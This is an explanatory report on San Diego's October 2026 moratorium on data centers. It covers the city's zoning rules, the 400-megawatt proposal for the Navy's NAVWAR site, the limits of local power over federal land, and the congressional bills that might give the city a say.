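# San Diego's Data Center Moratorium of October 2026

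## Data centers and how San Diego controls building

San Diego Mayor Todd Gloria ordered a pause on new data centers on 23 October 2026, and on 27 October the City Council voted unanimously for a 45-day moratorium. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026), both steps followed a developer's idea of putting a 400-megawatt data center on Navy land near Old Town, where the city's land use rules do not apply.

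### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers with their power and cooling equipment. The servers store data, such as bank records, or run programs, such as chatbots, for people elsewhere. A new California law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), defines a data center as a facility, or part of one, that houses computing equipment and its power and cooling systems mainly to process, store or distribute electronic data. The definition has no minimum size, and Manatt's *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers* pointed out that it could cover a financial firm's in-house computers.

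Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need cooling day and night. Some systems blow chilled air through the racks, and others pump liquid past the chips. Many release the heat outdoors by evaporating water. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) warns its members that the machinery's steady hum can disturb people living nearby. Customers expect the servers to keep working through a power cut. Batteries supply power for the first moments, and then backup generators, usually diesel, take over until grid power returns.

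Artificial intelligence has made new data centers larger. Training a language model means splitting one calculation across thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many sums at once. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so operators put them close together, in one building or on one campus. GPUs also use more power than the general-purpose chips in older servers, so the same floor area needs more electricity and cooling.

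Planners and utilities usually size a data center in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is one million watts and measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. The California research group Next 10 (2026) distinguishes it from the megawatt-hour, which is the amount of energy a site uses when it draws 1 MW for an hour. Abridged's *What is (and isn't) happening with data centers in the Sacramento region* (2026) describes an existing 52.7 MW campus in Sacramento. At full capacity for a year, that campus would use about 460,000 megawatt-hours. The "hyperscale" projects that have drawn heavy criticism around the country start at roughly 200 to 300 MW.

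### Who decides on new buildings

San Diego's mayor runs the city's departments, including Development Services, which issues building permits. The City Council makes the city's laws and must approve any zoning change. Both work from a general plan and a set of community plans, which lay out where homes, shops and industry should go and how densely. The land development code helps carry out those plans, according to the City of San Diego's *Official Zoning Map Divisions*. The code divides the city into zones and has a table of permitted uses for each one, along with limits on things like height, floor area and distance from the property line.

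City staff review the code every year at the direction of the mayor and council, and the council then adopts a batch of amendments. The City of San Diego ordinance for the 2022 update amended many sections. A new kind of building can still appear between updates, or take a form that the code's drafters did not anticipate.

The symbol beside the intended use in the table matters most to an owner. A "P" marks a permitted use, and the city has to grant the permit if the building also meets the zone's fixed standards. Planners call this by-right or ministerial approval, and staff handle it without a public hearing. A "C" means the owner needs a conditional use permit, and an "N" means a neighborhood use permit. Both are discretionary, so officials review the particular project and may refuse it or attach conditions. Under the *San Diego Municipal Code* (2014), the neighborhood use permit, the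 lighter of the two, is for uses with limited effects on their surroundings, but reviewers can still impose conditions to keep the use within the rules.

The difference also matters under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which applies when a public agency carries out a project itself, pays for part of it, or approves it using discretion. California Legislature staff, in an analysis of SB 887, describe a ministerial decision as one in which the official applies fixed standards and uses little or no personal judgment about whether the project is wise. A building permit is ministerial if the official may check only matters such as whether the zoning allows the structure and whether it is sound. CEQA exempts ministerial permits because studying a project's environmental effects could not change the decision.

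A discretionary permit triggers environmental review. The agency normally begins with an initial study. If it finds no significant effect, it adopts a short document called a negative declaration. If it finds a significant effect that changes to the project would remove, it adopts a mitigated negative declaration. Otherwise it must prepare a full environmental impact report. Some discretionary projects skip this review under categorical exemptions, a state list of project types that officials have found to be harmless as a class.

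### Permitted like a warehouse

On the day of the council vote, Gloria told KPBS radio's *Midday Edition* that data centers would "basically be permitted like warehouses" under the current rules (*San Diego Mayor Gloria on data centers, ALPR tech and more*). He added that without new protections the city might be unable to refuse one.

The code supports him, but indirectly. The table for industrial zones in the City of San Diego's *San Diego Municipal Code* (2025) has well over a hundred entries, including dairies, tire processing and zoological parks, but none for data centers and none under the name "warehouse". The same division makes it unlawful to use industrial land for a purpose the table omits. That wording alone could suggest that San Diego already bans data centers. Riverside treats its own code's omission of data centers as a ban, according to KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside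 take steps to restrict data center development* (2026).

When a use does not fit readily into the table in San Diego's code, the "City Manager" must find a category for it. The mayor took over the powers of that post two decades ago, and in practice the director of Development Services decides. Under the general zoning rules, reproduced in Building Code Wizard's *SDMC Ch.13 Art.1 Div.1*, staff compare the proposed use with the written description of each category, looking at its type, its intensity and the facilities it needs. If several descriptions fit, the one with "the most direct relationship" to the use applies. An applicant or property owner who disagrees can have the question put to the Planning Commission for a recommendation, but the section does not give neighbors that option.

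This also happened in 2009, when the code had no obvious place for medical marijuana cooperatives and the director's determination went to the commission for an interpretation (City of San Diego, *Zone Use Category Interpretation for Medical Marijuana Cooperatives and Collectives*, 2009).

For a data center, at least four entries in the table are plausible:

| Entry in the code | What it covers | Treatment in the ten industrial zones |
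|---|---|---|
| Distribution Facilities | Commercial storage and distribution of goods | Permitted in nine, with a special limit in one of them |
| Research & Development | Scientific research, including computational modeling, that leads to new products and processes | Permitted in all ten |
| Business Support | Personnel, printing, copying, photographic or communication services | Permitted in nine, with special limits in six of them |
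| Major Transmission, Relay, or Communications Switching Stations | Large telecommunications installations | Conditional use permit in nine, permitted in one |

Gloria did not name a category, but "Distribution Facilities" is the one that matches a warehouse. The fit is a little strained, since data are not goods in the ordinary sense. "Research & Development" would suit a laboratory training its own AI models better than a company renting out server space. The switching station is arguably the closest physical match, since it is a building full of electronics that moves other people's signals. It is also the only one of the four that would normally give the city discretion, and under the code, the rules for a separately listed use of this kind override those for a general category. So the city could perhaps have argued that a data center needed a conditional use permit. But it would have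 been relying on a debatable staff judgment about an entry meant for something else, and a developer with a great deal of money at stake would have had good reason to challenge it.

If the warehouse reading holds, a data center on an ordinary industrial lot needs building permits and similar approvals but no use permit. Further limits apply to land near an airport, environmentally sensitive land and certain protected industrial land. The table also requires a conditional use permit for a battery storage facility of more than an acre in nearly every industrial zone, and under the general rules that requirement applies even when the batteries serve another use on the same property. A developer who wanted a very large bank of batteries for a data center might therefore face discretionary review.

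NACo considers the effects of data centers closer to those of a factory than a warehouse. It reports that local governments have begun to require much larger setbacks for them than for standard buildings, typically 200 to 500 feet from homes or residential zones. The American Planning Association's *Zoning Practice* (2025) describes data centers as large, sometimes windowless buildings. They may look much like warehouses from the street, so someone at a permit counter could easily think of them that way. But rules for warehouses don't need to include tests for electricity demand or cooling noise, because warehouses rarely cause problems with either.

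San Diego County also has no rules specific to data centers, but outside the city limits it would treat a large one differently than the city does. The county would class it under "Major Impact Services and Utilities" and require a major use permit, which may bring environmental review. Staff-level approval, the concern in the city, has already happened in Gilroy, south of San Jose, where a city director approved an Amazon data center in 2025 with no requirement for commission or council review, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *Gilroy City Council adopts moratorium on new data centers*.

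A state law, SB 887, will close part of the gap when it takes effect in January 2027. It is one of seven data center laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 21 September 2026, according to Holland & Knight lawyers in Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook* (2026). Under the law, CEQA will apply to the "entitlements" for a data center "notwithstanding any other law," and cities will not be able to use categorical exemptions for private data centers. The office of the bill's author, State Senator Steve Padilla, presented it as clarifying that data centers are not ministerial projects exempt from CEQA. Lawyers at Mayer Brown read an earlier draft similarly, writing in Mondaq's *Proposed California legislation aims to reshape land use approvals for data centers* that compulsory review would bring some discretion into every data center approval.

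How much this changes in San Diego is uncertain. Manatt doubted that ending the exemptions would have wide practical effects. The law also does not define "entitlements," so the developer of a by-right project might argue that a plain building permit is not one. And CEQA gives a city no new power to refuse or change a project; that power has to come from another law, usually the city's own code. Under the current table, San Diego could have to study a data center's noise, water use and exhaust fumes but have no local standard for rejecting it. Such standards would have to go in the land development code, which the city plans to amend in 2027.

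### The data centers San Diego already has

The code has no entry for data centers, perhaps partly because the city has never had a big one. The San Diego region has about 20, all small and most within the city. Together they draw about 25 MW, an average of little more than 1 MW each. The Sacramento campus alone is twice the size of all the San Diego region's data centers combined. San Jose's draft standards for large energy users, which Legal 500 summarizes, start at 20 MW for one site, far more than a typical San Diego data center draws.

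Other parts of California have far more experience with data centers. Santa Clara, with about 133,000 residents, has 56 and collects $35 million a year in taxes from them, according to KTVU's *SF approves 45-day data center moratorium*. Los Angeles County has more than 70. The subject was still new in San Diego County in January 2026, when Supervisor Jim Desmond proposed having staff find out how many AI data centers the county had, how many more had been proposed and where zoning would allow them, according to the minutes of San Diego County (2026).

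A data center of about 1 MW can go into an ordinary commercial or industrial building without much strain on its surroundings, and it hardly matters which line of the table a permit clerk puts it under. But the 400 MW data center suggested for the Navy's land would have been sixteen times the size of all the region's existing data centers combined.

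## The proposed data center on Navy land

The idea of a 400 MW data center came from Manchester Financial Group, a San Diego developer that has been negotiating with the Navy since 2024 over rebuilding the Navy's Old Town Campus. The campus covers about 70 acres between Interstate 5 and Pacific Highway, a mile and a half from downtown and half a mile from the airport. Most people call it NAVWAR, after its main occupant, the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, which handles the Navy's networks and cybersecurity.

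### A headquarters in exchange for land

About 5,000 people work at NAVWAR, in former factories that built B-24 bombers during the Second World War. The Navy considers the buildings obsolete and bad for the command's work (O'Rourke, 2024, *Navy Selects Potential Master Developer for 70.3-acre Navy Old Town Campus*). Replacing them would take about 1.7 million square feet of offices, laboratories and warehouses. The Navy could ask Congress for the money or find a developer willing to pay for the new buildings in return for the use of some of the land.

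In 2019 the city and the regional planning agency, SANDAG, told the Navy that they wanted to lead the redevelopment. They wanted a central transit station connected to the airport, according to Axios' *Navy picks Manchester (again) for NAVWAR project* (2024), but SANDAG later shifted its attention to a site downtown. The Navy went ahead with its own studies. From May to August 2021 it took public comments on a draft environmental impact statement, the report that federal law requires before an agency starts a project likely to have significant effects. The private development in that draft ranged from 4,400 to 10,000 homes, with towers up to 350 feet tall, according to the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Navy selects Manchester/Edgemoor team to redevelop NAVWAR* (2024).

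The Navy invited developers to bid in November 2022. On 9 January 2024 it chose Manchester and a Virginia company, Edgemoor Infrastructure & Real Estate, as its "potential master developer." It began exclusive negotiations with the team but had not made a final award. It also kept studying a smaller project that would house only NAVWAR and use ordinary military construction money.

KPBS (2024) reported that under the proposed exchange, the developers would first build the Navy's new facilities at no charge and receive development rights to the rest of the site. The Navy would still own the land and lease it out. Greg Geisen, the Navy's project manager, told a community planning board in June 2026 that the lease could run for 99 years, according to Times of San Diego (2026). Manchester made a similar deal in 2006, when it took a 99-year lease on Navy land downtown and agreed to build the Navy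 a headquarters there.

In November 2024, the developers sent the city a preliminary plan for 8,900 homes, 2.8 million square feet of commercial space, two hotels, and 281,000 square feet of shops and restaurants (GlobeSt, 2024). The larger of the site's two parcels, 47 acres on the freeway side, would be entirely private. On the other parcel, the Navy would get two buildings and an underground garage alongside more private development. Ted Eldredge, Manchester's chief executive, had earlier promised "a little mini downtown" (NBC San Diego, *Developer envisions ‘mini downtown' on NAVWAR site near San Diego's Old Town*).

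Some neighbors disliked that plan too. At the June 2026 meeting, residents complained about traffic, and one was "horrified" at the thought of tall towers beside a crowded freeway. Some were surprised to learn that the Navy owned the land. Geisen said the Navy had five alternatives for the property and would move about 645,000 square feet of its space to other bases. The Times of San Diego account of the meeting does not mention a data center.

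### The 400-megawatt idea

Voice of San Diego's *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site* (2026) made the proposal public on 15 October 2026. The reporter, MacKenzie Elmer, had requested public records after receiving a tip. A week after the article appeared, she described the records on KPBS's *Data center pushback; Montgomery-Gibbs airport pollution; New day center offers homeless services* (2026). In one email, the developer, who was about to fly to Doha, Qatar, asked San Diego Community Power, the public agency that buys electricity for the city and several neighbors, what it would cost to supply a 400 MW data center.

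The emails also showed that the developer had asked San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), the utility that owns the local grid, for an engineering study of the load. SDG&E is a private company, so Elmer could not use a records request to find out whether it had done the study. At 400 MW, the data center would use about as much power as 300,000 homes and would probably be the largest in California. A project that has caused a similar dispute in Imperial County, east of San Diego, would draw about 330 MW.

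Eldredge replied that a data center was one of several possibilities, along with a hotel, a medical center, a university campus, a defense industry campus and a life science facility. He wrote that his team had held "early, informational conversations with energy providers," but that there were no negotiations or agreements. He told KPBS that the project would include homes whatever the final design (*San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus*). By 20 October the company was promising that housing would be a "major part" of the project, though a data center was still possible (Elmer, 2026, *Manchester Group Promises Housing Will Be ‘Major Part’ of NAVWAR Development*).

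The records are consistent with Eldredge's account. Asking for a price and a study does not commit anyone to build, but the company had a specific size in mind and had approached both the agency that might buy the power and the utility that would have to deliver it. The proposal was therefore further along than an entry on a list of possible uses. The exchange with the Navy may also help explain the interest in a data center. The developers have to finance a headquarters before they can earn much from the rest of the site, which gives them a reason to seek tenants who would pay more than apartment renters. Manchester has not given this as its reason.

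Rep. Scott Peters, a Democrat whose district includes the site, publicly opposed the idea the day after the story appeared. He wants housing there because the land is near downtown, the freeway and the Old Town Transit Center. He said a data center "isn't neighborhood serving" and belongs somewhere more remote and industrial.

Councilmember Marni von Wilpert, who was then running for Congress in another district, told KPBS that Manchester had briefed her on the project with glossy brochures and slides, but nobody had suggested that it might include a data center. She called that unfair and not transparent. The emails went back about a year, so the company had been asking about power for some time before officials heard of it. It is unclear whether the briefings took place before or after those inquiries began.

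Residents and elected officials then protested at City Hall, where speakers raised concerns about pollution, noise and strain on local resources. Matthew Berger, who co-owns a business less than a mile from the site, told ABC 10 News San Diego that a data center "doesn't make jobs for anyone." That is an exaggeration, since building a data center takes workers and running one takes some staff. Still, 70 acres of homes, shops and hotels would probably bring many more people to his neighborhood. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera saw the proposal as a warning that other parts of San Diego could face similar proposals.

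### Why the moratorium does not bind the site

Elo-Rivera's point helps explain why the council passed a moratorium that could not stop the project that prompted it. The NAVWAR site is inside the city limits, but the city has no authority over what the Navy builds there. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state and local law and gives Congress power over federal property, so a city cannot apply its zoning to a Navy campus unless Congress consents.

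Under a moratorium, city staff stop accepting or approving permit applications for a particular kind of building, and owners cannot legally build without a permit. The NAVWAR project does not need city permits because the federal government owns the land, KPBS reported.

SB 887, the new state law on environmental review of data centers, also gives the city nothing to review, because the project on the Navy's land doesn't need the city's approval. A separate permit from a state or regional agency might still require some review.

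Congress has less control than usual over the project. The Navy normally needs an appropriation to build a new headquarters, and Congress can attach conditions to the money. Here, the developers would pay for the building in exchange for land rights. KPBS concluded that this left lawmakers with "little to no leverage" over the design. City Hall "would be near powerless to stop" the project, according to Voice of San Diego's *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (2026).

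The developers did send the city their 2024 plan, however, and their team includes a firm responsible for entitlements, the approvals that a developer normally needs from a local government. Eldredge promised at the time to work with everyone involved "through the entitlement process." Even on federal land, a company may want the city's cooperation, perhaps because its tenants will depend on the surrounding streets and pipes. But that cooperation is voluntary, and a developer that expected the city to refuse would have little reason to ask.

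### How far local law reaches a private tenant

The Navy's exemption is clearest when it builds something for itself. The exemption is less clear for a company that rents federal land to run a business, because the company is not part of the government.

The main law on such leases is section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code. It lets the head of a military department lease out land that the department is keeping but does not currently need, if the lease would promote national defense or the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value but can pay in kind, including by constructing buildings for the military, so a headquarters can serve as rent. The section does not require a city's approval.

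It does allow state and local governments to tax the tenant's interest in the property. Rep. Dina Titus of Nevada worries that communities will miss out on taxes when companies build data centers on federal land, according to KUNC's *Lawmakers call for transparency of approvals process for data centers* (2026). On land leased from the military, at least, local governments in San Diego might be able to tax a data center even if they had no power to reject it.

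The most relevant court decision is *Ventura County v. Gulf Oil*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 1979. Gulf had leased land in a national forest to drill for oil, and Ventura County, northwest of Los Angeles, demanded that the company first get a county land use permit. The court ruled that the county could not require one, because federal officials had authorized the drilling on federal land and the county could not forbid it, even temporarily. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1980 without writing an opinion. The facts are close to San Diego's, since both cases involve a California local government that wanted to prevent a private tenant's use of federal land. Because the ruling covers temporary bans, it is a serious obstacle to applying a moratorium to NAVWAR.

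The Supreme Court left more room for local rules in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987). Granite Rock was mining limestone in a national forest at Big Sur, and the state's Coastal Commission wanted it to get a permit. The court ruled five to four that federal law did not bar every condition the commission might impose. It distinguished land use planning, which determines how land is used, from environmental regulation, which limits the damage from the use the owner has chosen. The majority assumed that federal law displaced state land use planning in national forests, but it held that reasonable environmental rules could still apply.

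A moratorium on data centers is land use planning in this sense because it rules out a use. Limits on exhaust from backup generators, and perhaps on noise, look more like environmental regulation. California agencies could reasonably argue that such limits apply to a private operator at NAVWAR. A limit too strict for any data center to meet would probably count as a ban.

Both cases concerned the laws on mining and drilling in national forests, so neither settles the question for a military lease. A court might give the Navy more freedom than the Forest Service, particularly if the data center did some work for the military. Even less state law applies on bases where the state has given up its jurisdiction. Most likely, state and local rules could make a data center at NAVWAR somewhat cleaner or quieter but could not keep it out.

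### Data centers on other military land

The federal government has been inviting companies to put data centers on its bases since 2025. Executive Order 14318, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July of that year, directs the Defense Department to identify suitable sites on military installations and lease them competitively under section 2667 for large data center projects. It also directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits. The projects it targets are mostly for AI and add more than 100 MW of demand.

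That October the Air Force offered about 3,000 acres at five bases. More than two-thirds of the land was at Edwards Air Force Base, in the desert north of Los Angeles (Freeman, 2025, *Air Force Opens Bases for $500M AI Data Center Bids*). Each project had to be worth at least $500 million and need 100 MW of power, and the leases would probably last 50 years. The data centers did not have to do any work for the military.

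The Army has gone further. Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the investment firm Carlyle would pay to build and operate a data center at Fort Bliss, in El Paso, where the Army is aiming for about 100 MW of computing in 2027. Carlyle and the data center company CyrusOne are developing projects on Army land in Texas and Utah, according to TechRadar's *Public lands belong in public hands*. The Utah site is Dugway Proving Ground, a remote desert range where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons.

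The Navy is working with CyrusOne and Ameresco, an energy company, on a 100 MW AI data center at Naval Air Station Lemoore, according to SOFX's *Navy Plans AI Data Center at California Base* (2025). Lemoore is in the farmland of California's Central Valley. Ameresco is leasing the land from the Defense Department, and the companies expect the first phase to open by 2027, according to EnergyTech's *Ameresco, CyrusOne Building AI Data Center, Microgrid at California Master Jet Base*.

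The Navy has already accepted a private data center on one of its California bases, but the NAVWAR proposal is four times as large, and its site is next to a trolley station rather than a rural runway. The competition that Manchester won began well before the executive order, and the Navy and the developers presented it as a way to build homes, shops and offices.

Rep. Mike Levin, whose district is north of the city, has described the NAVWAR data center as one "pushed by the Trump Administration," but based on the public records so far, the idea appears to have come from the developer. The administration's policy does give the Navy a reason to agree if Manchester asks. The land's exemption from San Diego's rules does not depend on that policy, so the city would not gain any power over NAVWAR if a new president canceled the order.

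### The environmental statement

The Navy's environmental review will give San Diego its first formal chance to influence the decision. The Navy says it must finish the environmental impact statement and sign a Record of Decision, which announces its choice, before the project can begin. KPBS reports that an updated statement is due in 2027.

The 2021 draft covered homes, offices and transit. A data center would raise different questions, including where 400 MW would come from and how much exhaust the backup generators would produce near the homes. If the Navy approved one after studying mainly apartments, the city or a residents' group could sue under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the law that requires the statement.

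A dispute in Boulder City, Nevada, shows how such a challenge can work. After residents objected to a data center on city land there, the developer also asked the federal Bureau of Land Management to let it replace a planned solar project with a data center on federal land nearby. The bureau agreed in June 2026 without a new environmental review, treating the data center as much the same project as the solar farm. Boulder City appealed, and in September an Interior Department appeals judge halted the project, finding that it appeared to lack proper environmental studies and public input. In October the approval was set aside for further review, according to KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the policy, but the project has not been canceled.

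The Navy is less likely to make that mistake, since it is already preparing a full environmental impact statement. San Diego would also have to sue in federal court, because the Interior Department's appeals system doesn't cover the Navy. Even if the Navy properly studied a data center and found serious harm, NEPA would still allow it to approve the project. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, which makes it harder for challengers to win.

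Federal rules for environmental reviews have also loosened. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn most of the regulations that bound all federal agencies, leaving each to write its own procedures, according to KUNC's *Stanton, Arizona Democratic delegation demand answers about data center proposals* (2026). The National Environmental Policy Act is still in force. A lawsuit could delay a project for a long time even if the city eventually lost, and delay is expensive for a developer that has to finance a Navy headquarters first.

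The Navy has said its review must also satisfy the Coastal Zone Management Act, which requires federal activities that affect the coast to follow the state's coastal program as far as practicable. If the Navy finds that the project would affect coastal resources, the law could give the California Coastal Commission a say, even though the city has none.

### Lobbying and the bill in Congress

The simplest way to stop the data center would be to persuade the Navy or the developers to drop it. The Navy will be the landlord and can refuse to allow a data center in the lease. When the Navy chose Manchester and Edgemoor, its regional commander, Rear Admiral Brad Rosen, said that a project good for the Navy "should also provide positive impacts to the community." City officials can publicly press the Navy to honor that statement, though it is not legally binding.

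KPBS's *Mayor Gloria signs moratorium on data centers in city* (2026) reported that the mayor's order also directs his government affairs staff to develop or support legislation on data centers, including those on state or federal property beyond the city's land use authority. Congress could give San Diego authority over data centers on federal land, because the *Ventura County* ruling rests on the supremacy of federal law and Congress can choose to make a federal project subject to local approval.

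Elo-Rivera asked Congress for help during the council vote on 27 October. Two days later, four of the region's House members, Sara Jacobs, Peters, Levin and Juan Vargas, all Democrats, said they would introduce a bill. It would block a commercial data center at NAVWAR unless local government was consulted and gave its approval, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Scott Peters, Mike Levin, Juan Vargas Announce Bill* (2026). Jacobs called the change from housing to a data center a "bait and switch." The announcement's headline refers to a bill to "stop" construction, but the members described a local veto, which would leave a future city council free to let the project proceed.

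The announcement included no bill number or text, and by early December there was no sign that the members had introduced the bill. It was therefore unclear which local body would have to approve a data center, or whether a smaller one serving mainly the Navy would count as commercial. Jacobs told Elmer (2026), in *Congress Could Give San Diego More Say Over Proposed Data Center*, that the bill would apply only to NAVWAR. If it did not pass before the new Congress took office in January 2027, she would try to add it to the next National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy, according to KPBS's reprint of the story. That would normally be the act for fiscal 2028, which Congress would write during 2027.

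Several broader bills would not cover the NAVWAR site. The Protecting Our Public Lands from Data Centers Act, H.R. 11002, which Rep. Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced in November, covers land under the Interior Department and the Forest Service but not the Navy. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Rep. Tom Barrett of Michigan, would protect local zoning power only on land the federal government does not own.

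Rep. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan proposed a much broader measure in June 2026, an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill that would have banned AI data centers on all federal land. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Tlaib, 2026) expressly included land under the Defense Department. In July she introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9939, the *No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). House Republicans blocked that bill, but she plans to revive it, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (American Journal News, 2026).

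The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July with a clause that could affect NAVWAR indirectly. Rep. Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, wrote the clause to keep certain foreign-made circuit boards, chips and other parts out of commercial data centers on leased military land, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The Army said the clause could endanger more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment. American manufacturers do not yet make some of the parts, a senior Army official told reporters in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). If the clause became law, a company leasing land at NAVWAR could have trouble equipping a data center, regardless of San Diego's position on the project.

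Rep. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, focused on how data centers would affect the bases themselves. His amendment (Garamendi, 2026) calls for noise and light assessments and proof that a data center would not interfere with training or operations. "We're not opposed to data centers," he told Obis (2026) in *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects*, but he wanted to be sure they would not degrade the base. Those tests would do little for people living across the street from NAVWAR, an office campus with no runway or firing range.

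Another amendment, from a member whose district includes El Paso, was too narrow to cover the NAVWAR proposal. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Escobar, 2026) would have required a certification for Army projects that use more than two gigawatts, five times the NAVWAR proposal's demand. Congress was still working on the final defense bill in early December, so it was unclear whether the House's data center language would stay in it.

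The San Diego members' bill will have better prospects in 2027. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Jacobs thinks Republicans have also come to see the need for local support. The November results are some evidence for her view, since voters backed restrictions or rejected measures favorable to data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, by KVNF's count.

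A clause about one 70-acre site would probably have its best chance of becoming law as part of the defense act, which Congress passes every year and presidents seldom veto. Jacobs sits on the House committee that writes the act. But the fiscal 2028 act may not pass until late 2027, and the Navy could finish its environmental statement before then.

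## The mayor's order and the council's ordinance

San Diego acted on the land it controls within two weeks of the 400 MW proposal becoming public. Mayor Gloria signed his executive order on Friday, 23 October, eight days after the proposal became public, and the council adopted the moratorium the following Tuesday. Congress may take a year or more to decide whether the city gets a say over the Navy's land.

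### What Gloria signed

Voice of San Diego's *City Hall Pursues Temporary Data Center Ban, New Laws* (2026) reported the plan early that Friday, but reporters then described the order differently. KPBS wrote that Gloria had "signed a moratorium" on data centers in the city. ABC 10 News San Diego reported that he had directed city staff to develop one. According to KOGO News' *Temporary Freeze On San Diego Data Centers* (2026), the order was "calling for" a moratorium, which would halt projects only if the council approved it.

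Whether the mayor's order imposed a moratorium or only asked for one would have mattered to anyone who wanted a permit that weekend. A moratorium would have required staff to stop approving data centers on Friday, while a request would have left the old rules in place until the council voted.

The second reading is much more likely. Despite its opening line, the KPBS story also described the pause as depending on the council. The mayor can tell city departments how to do their work, but he can't take away an applicant's right to a by-right permit by telling staff to refuse it. California's law on temporary moratoriums also gives the power to adopt them to a city's legislative body, which in San Diego is the council.

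After the vote, Gloria thanked the council for its "unanimous ratification" of the moratorium, which suggested that the council was confirming a decision already made. But in his interview with KPBS on the day of the vote, he was still worried about new applications, asking, "What if someone would show up in our permitting department today?" He would have had no reason to worry about this if his order had already stopped the permits.

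Gloria has used executive orders to instruct city departments before. The City of San Diego's *Executive Order No. 2025-1* (2025), on federal immigration raids, opens with "whereas" clauses giving his reasons. Nashville's mayor, Freddie O'Connell, also used an order to support a data center moratorium that needed his council's help. In Executive Order 59, he gave the city government's support to work already under way on a moratorium for large data centers and told departments to find lawful ways to protect residents, according to Metro Nashville, the combined city and county government.

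Gloria's order helped bring a moratorium before the council within four days and set out how the city would prepare permanent rules. The order probably didn't stop any permits by itself.

### The working group and the 180-day deadline

The order provides for a Data Center Stakeholder Working Group. The mayor's office said its members would have expertise in fields including technology, utilities, water, land use, housing and community advocacy. Gloria told KPBS that he also wanted interested parties and the public to help develop the rules.

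KPBS reported the fields but no names, and the choice of people could matter a good deal. The utilities seat could go to SDG&E, which earns a return on the equipment it builds to serve customers, or to a longtime opponent of its rate increases. "Technology" could mean a data center company or a university engineer. The reported list doesn't include labor unions or public health experts, although the council made union labor one of its conditions a few days later.

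It is also unclear whether the group or city staff will write the recommendations. KPBS first reported that the city would create the group to prepare them, but its account of the vote said city staff would prepare them with the group's guidance. Either way, the group can only advise the mayor and council.

Staff have 180 days to deliver "preliminary recommendations." The deadline is 21 April 2027 if the period began with Gloria's signature, or 25 April if it began with the vote. The amendments themselves need public hearings and would come later in the year. The first moratorium lasts only a quarter as long as the staff's 180 days, so the city is protected for the full period only if the council extends the pause.

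According to KPBS, the working group and the deadline also depended on the council's vote. Gloria probably didn't need permission to have his staff study data centers or to invite people onto an advisory group. But linking the group and the deadline to the moratorium meant the council members who would later have to adopt the rules had supported the process for writing them.

The instruction to seek legislation also looks like one the mayor could issue alone. It covers state property as well as federal land. San Diego generally can't apply its zoning to a state university campus, for example, so the city could ask the legislature for some control over data centers there. Gloria's office has experience with state legislation, and on 30 August 2026 the city announced that housing bills he had sponsored were going to the governor. In California, a bill's sponsor is a person or group outside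 the legislature that promotes it and often helps draft it.

### What the ordinance stops

The council's ordinance has the legal force that the mayor's order lacked. KPBS described the ordinance as a moratorium on the "permitting, approval and development" of data centers within the city limits. While the moratorium lasts, a developer with a suitable industrial lot can't get the by-right permit that Gloria had worried about.

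"Development" is broader than "permitting" and could cover a project that has its permits but isn't finished. KPBS did not say how San Diego treats such a project. Gilroy's moratorium, which is based on the same state law, does not affect the Amazon data center already under construction there, according to the Gilroy Dispatch.

It is also unclear whether city staff can still accept applications. Gilroy's staff cannot accept, process or approve them. Imperial County's staff can accept and process applications but cannot approve them, according to inewsource (2026). Processing can take months, so a company in Imperial County could have its paperwork almost finished when the moratorium ends, while one in Gilroy would have to start from the beginning.

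One amendment to San Diego's moratorium requires staff to tell the council about proposed data centers, so the council evidently expected some proposals to continue. These might be informal inquiries. In Gilroy, for example, Amazon has submitted a "pre-application" for a second data center, and city staff think they would probably reject a formal application during that city's moratorium.

Accounts also differ on whether the ordinance covers only large data centers. On the morning of the vote, Voice of San Diego's *Trump Wants Data Centers on Military Land* (2026) called the measure a temporary ban on "large" data centers. *City council unanimously pauses data center construction* (Sitton, 2026) described a pause on data centers in general, as did KPBS, which reported no minimum in megawatts or floor area. "Large" may have been a reporter's shorthand for the kind of project that people were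 worried about.

Without a minimum size, the ordinance stops small data centers as well as 400 MW campuses. San Diego's existing data centers draw little more than 1 MW on average, so a 20 MW minimum, the figure in San Jose's draft standards, would let companies keep building similar ones.

The definition also determines whether the moratorium covers the server rooms that hospitals, universities and biotechnology companies often have. San Francisco's moratorium, which its mayor approved a week before Gloria signed his order, uses the definition in SB 887, with no minimum size, but exempts data centers that are accessory to another use. Oakland's definition is broader but excludes server rooms that are incidental to a permitted main use, according to Legal 500. If San Diego's ordinance has no similar exemption, a laboratory whose plans include a server room could have trouble getting a building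 permit.

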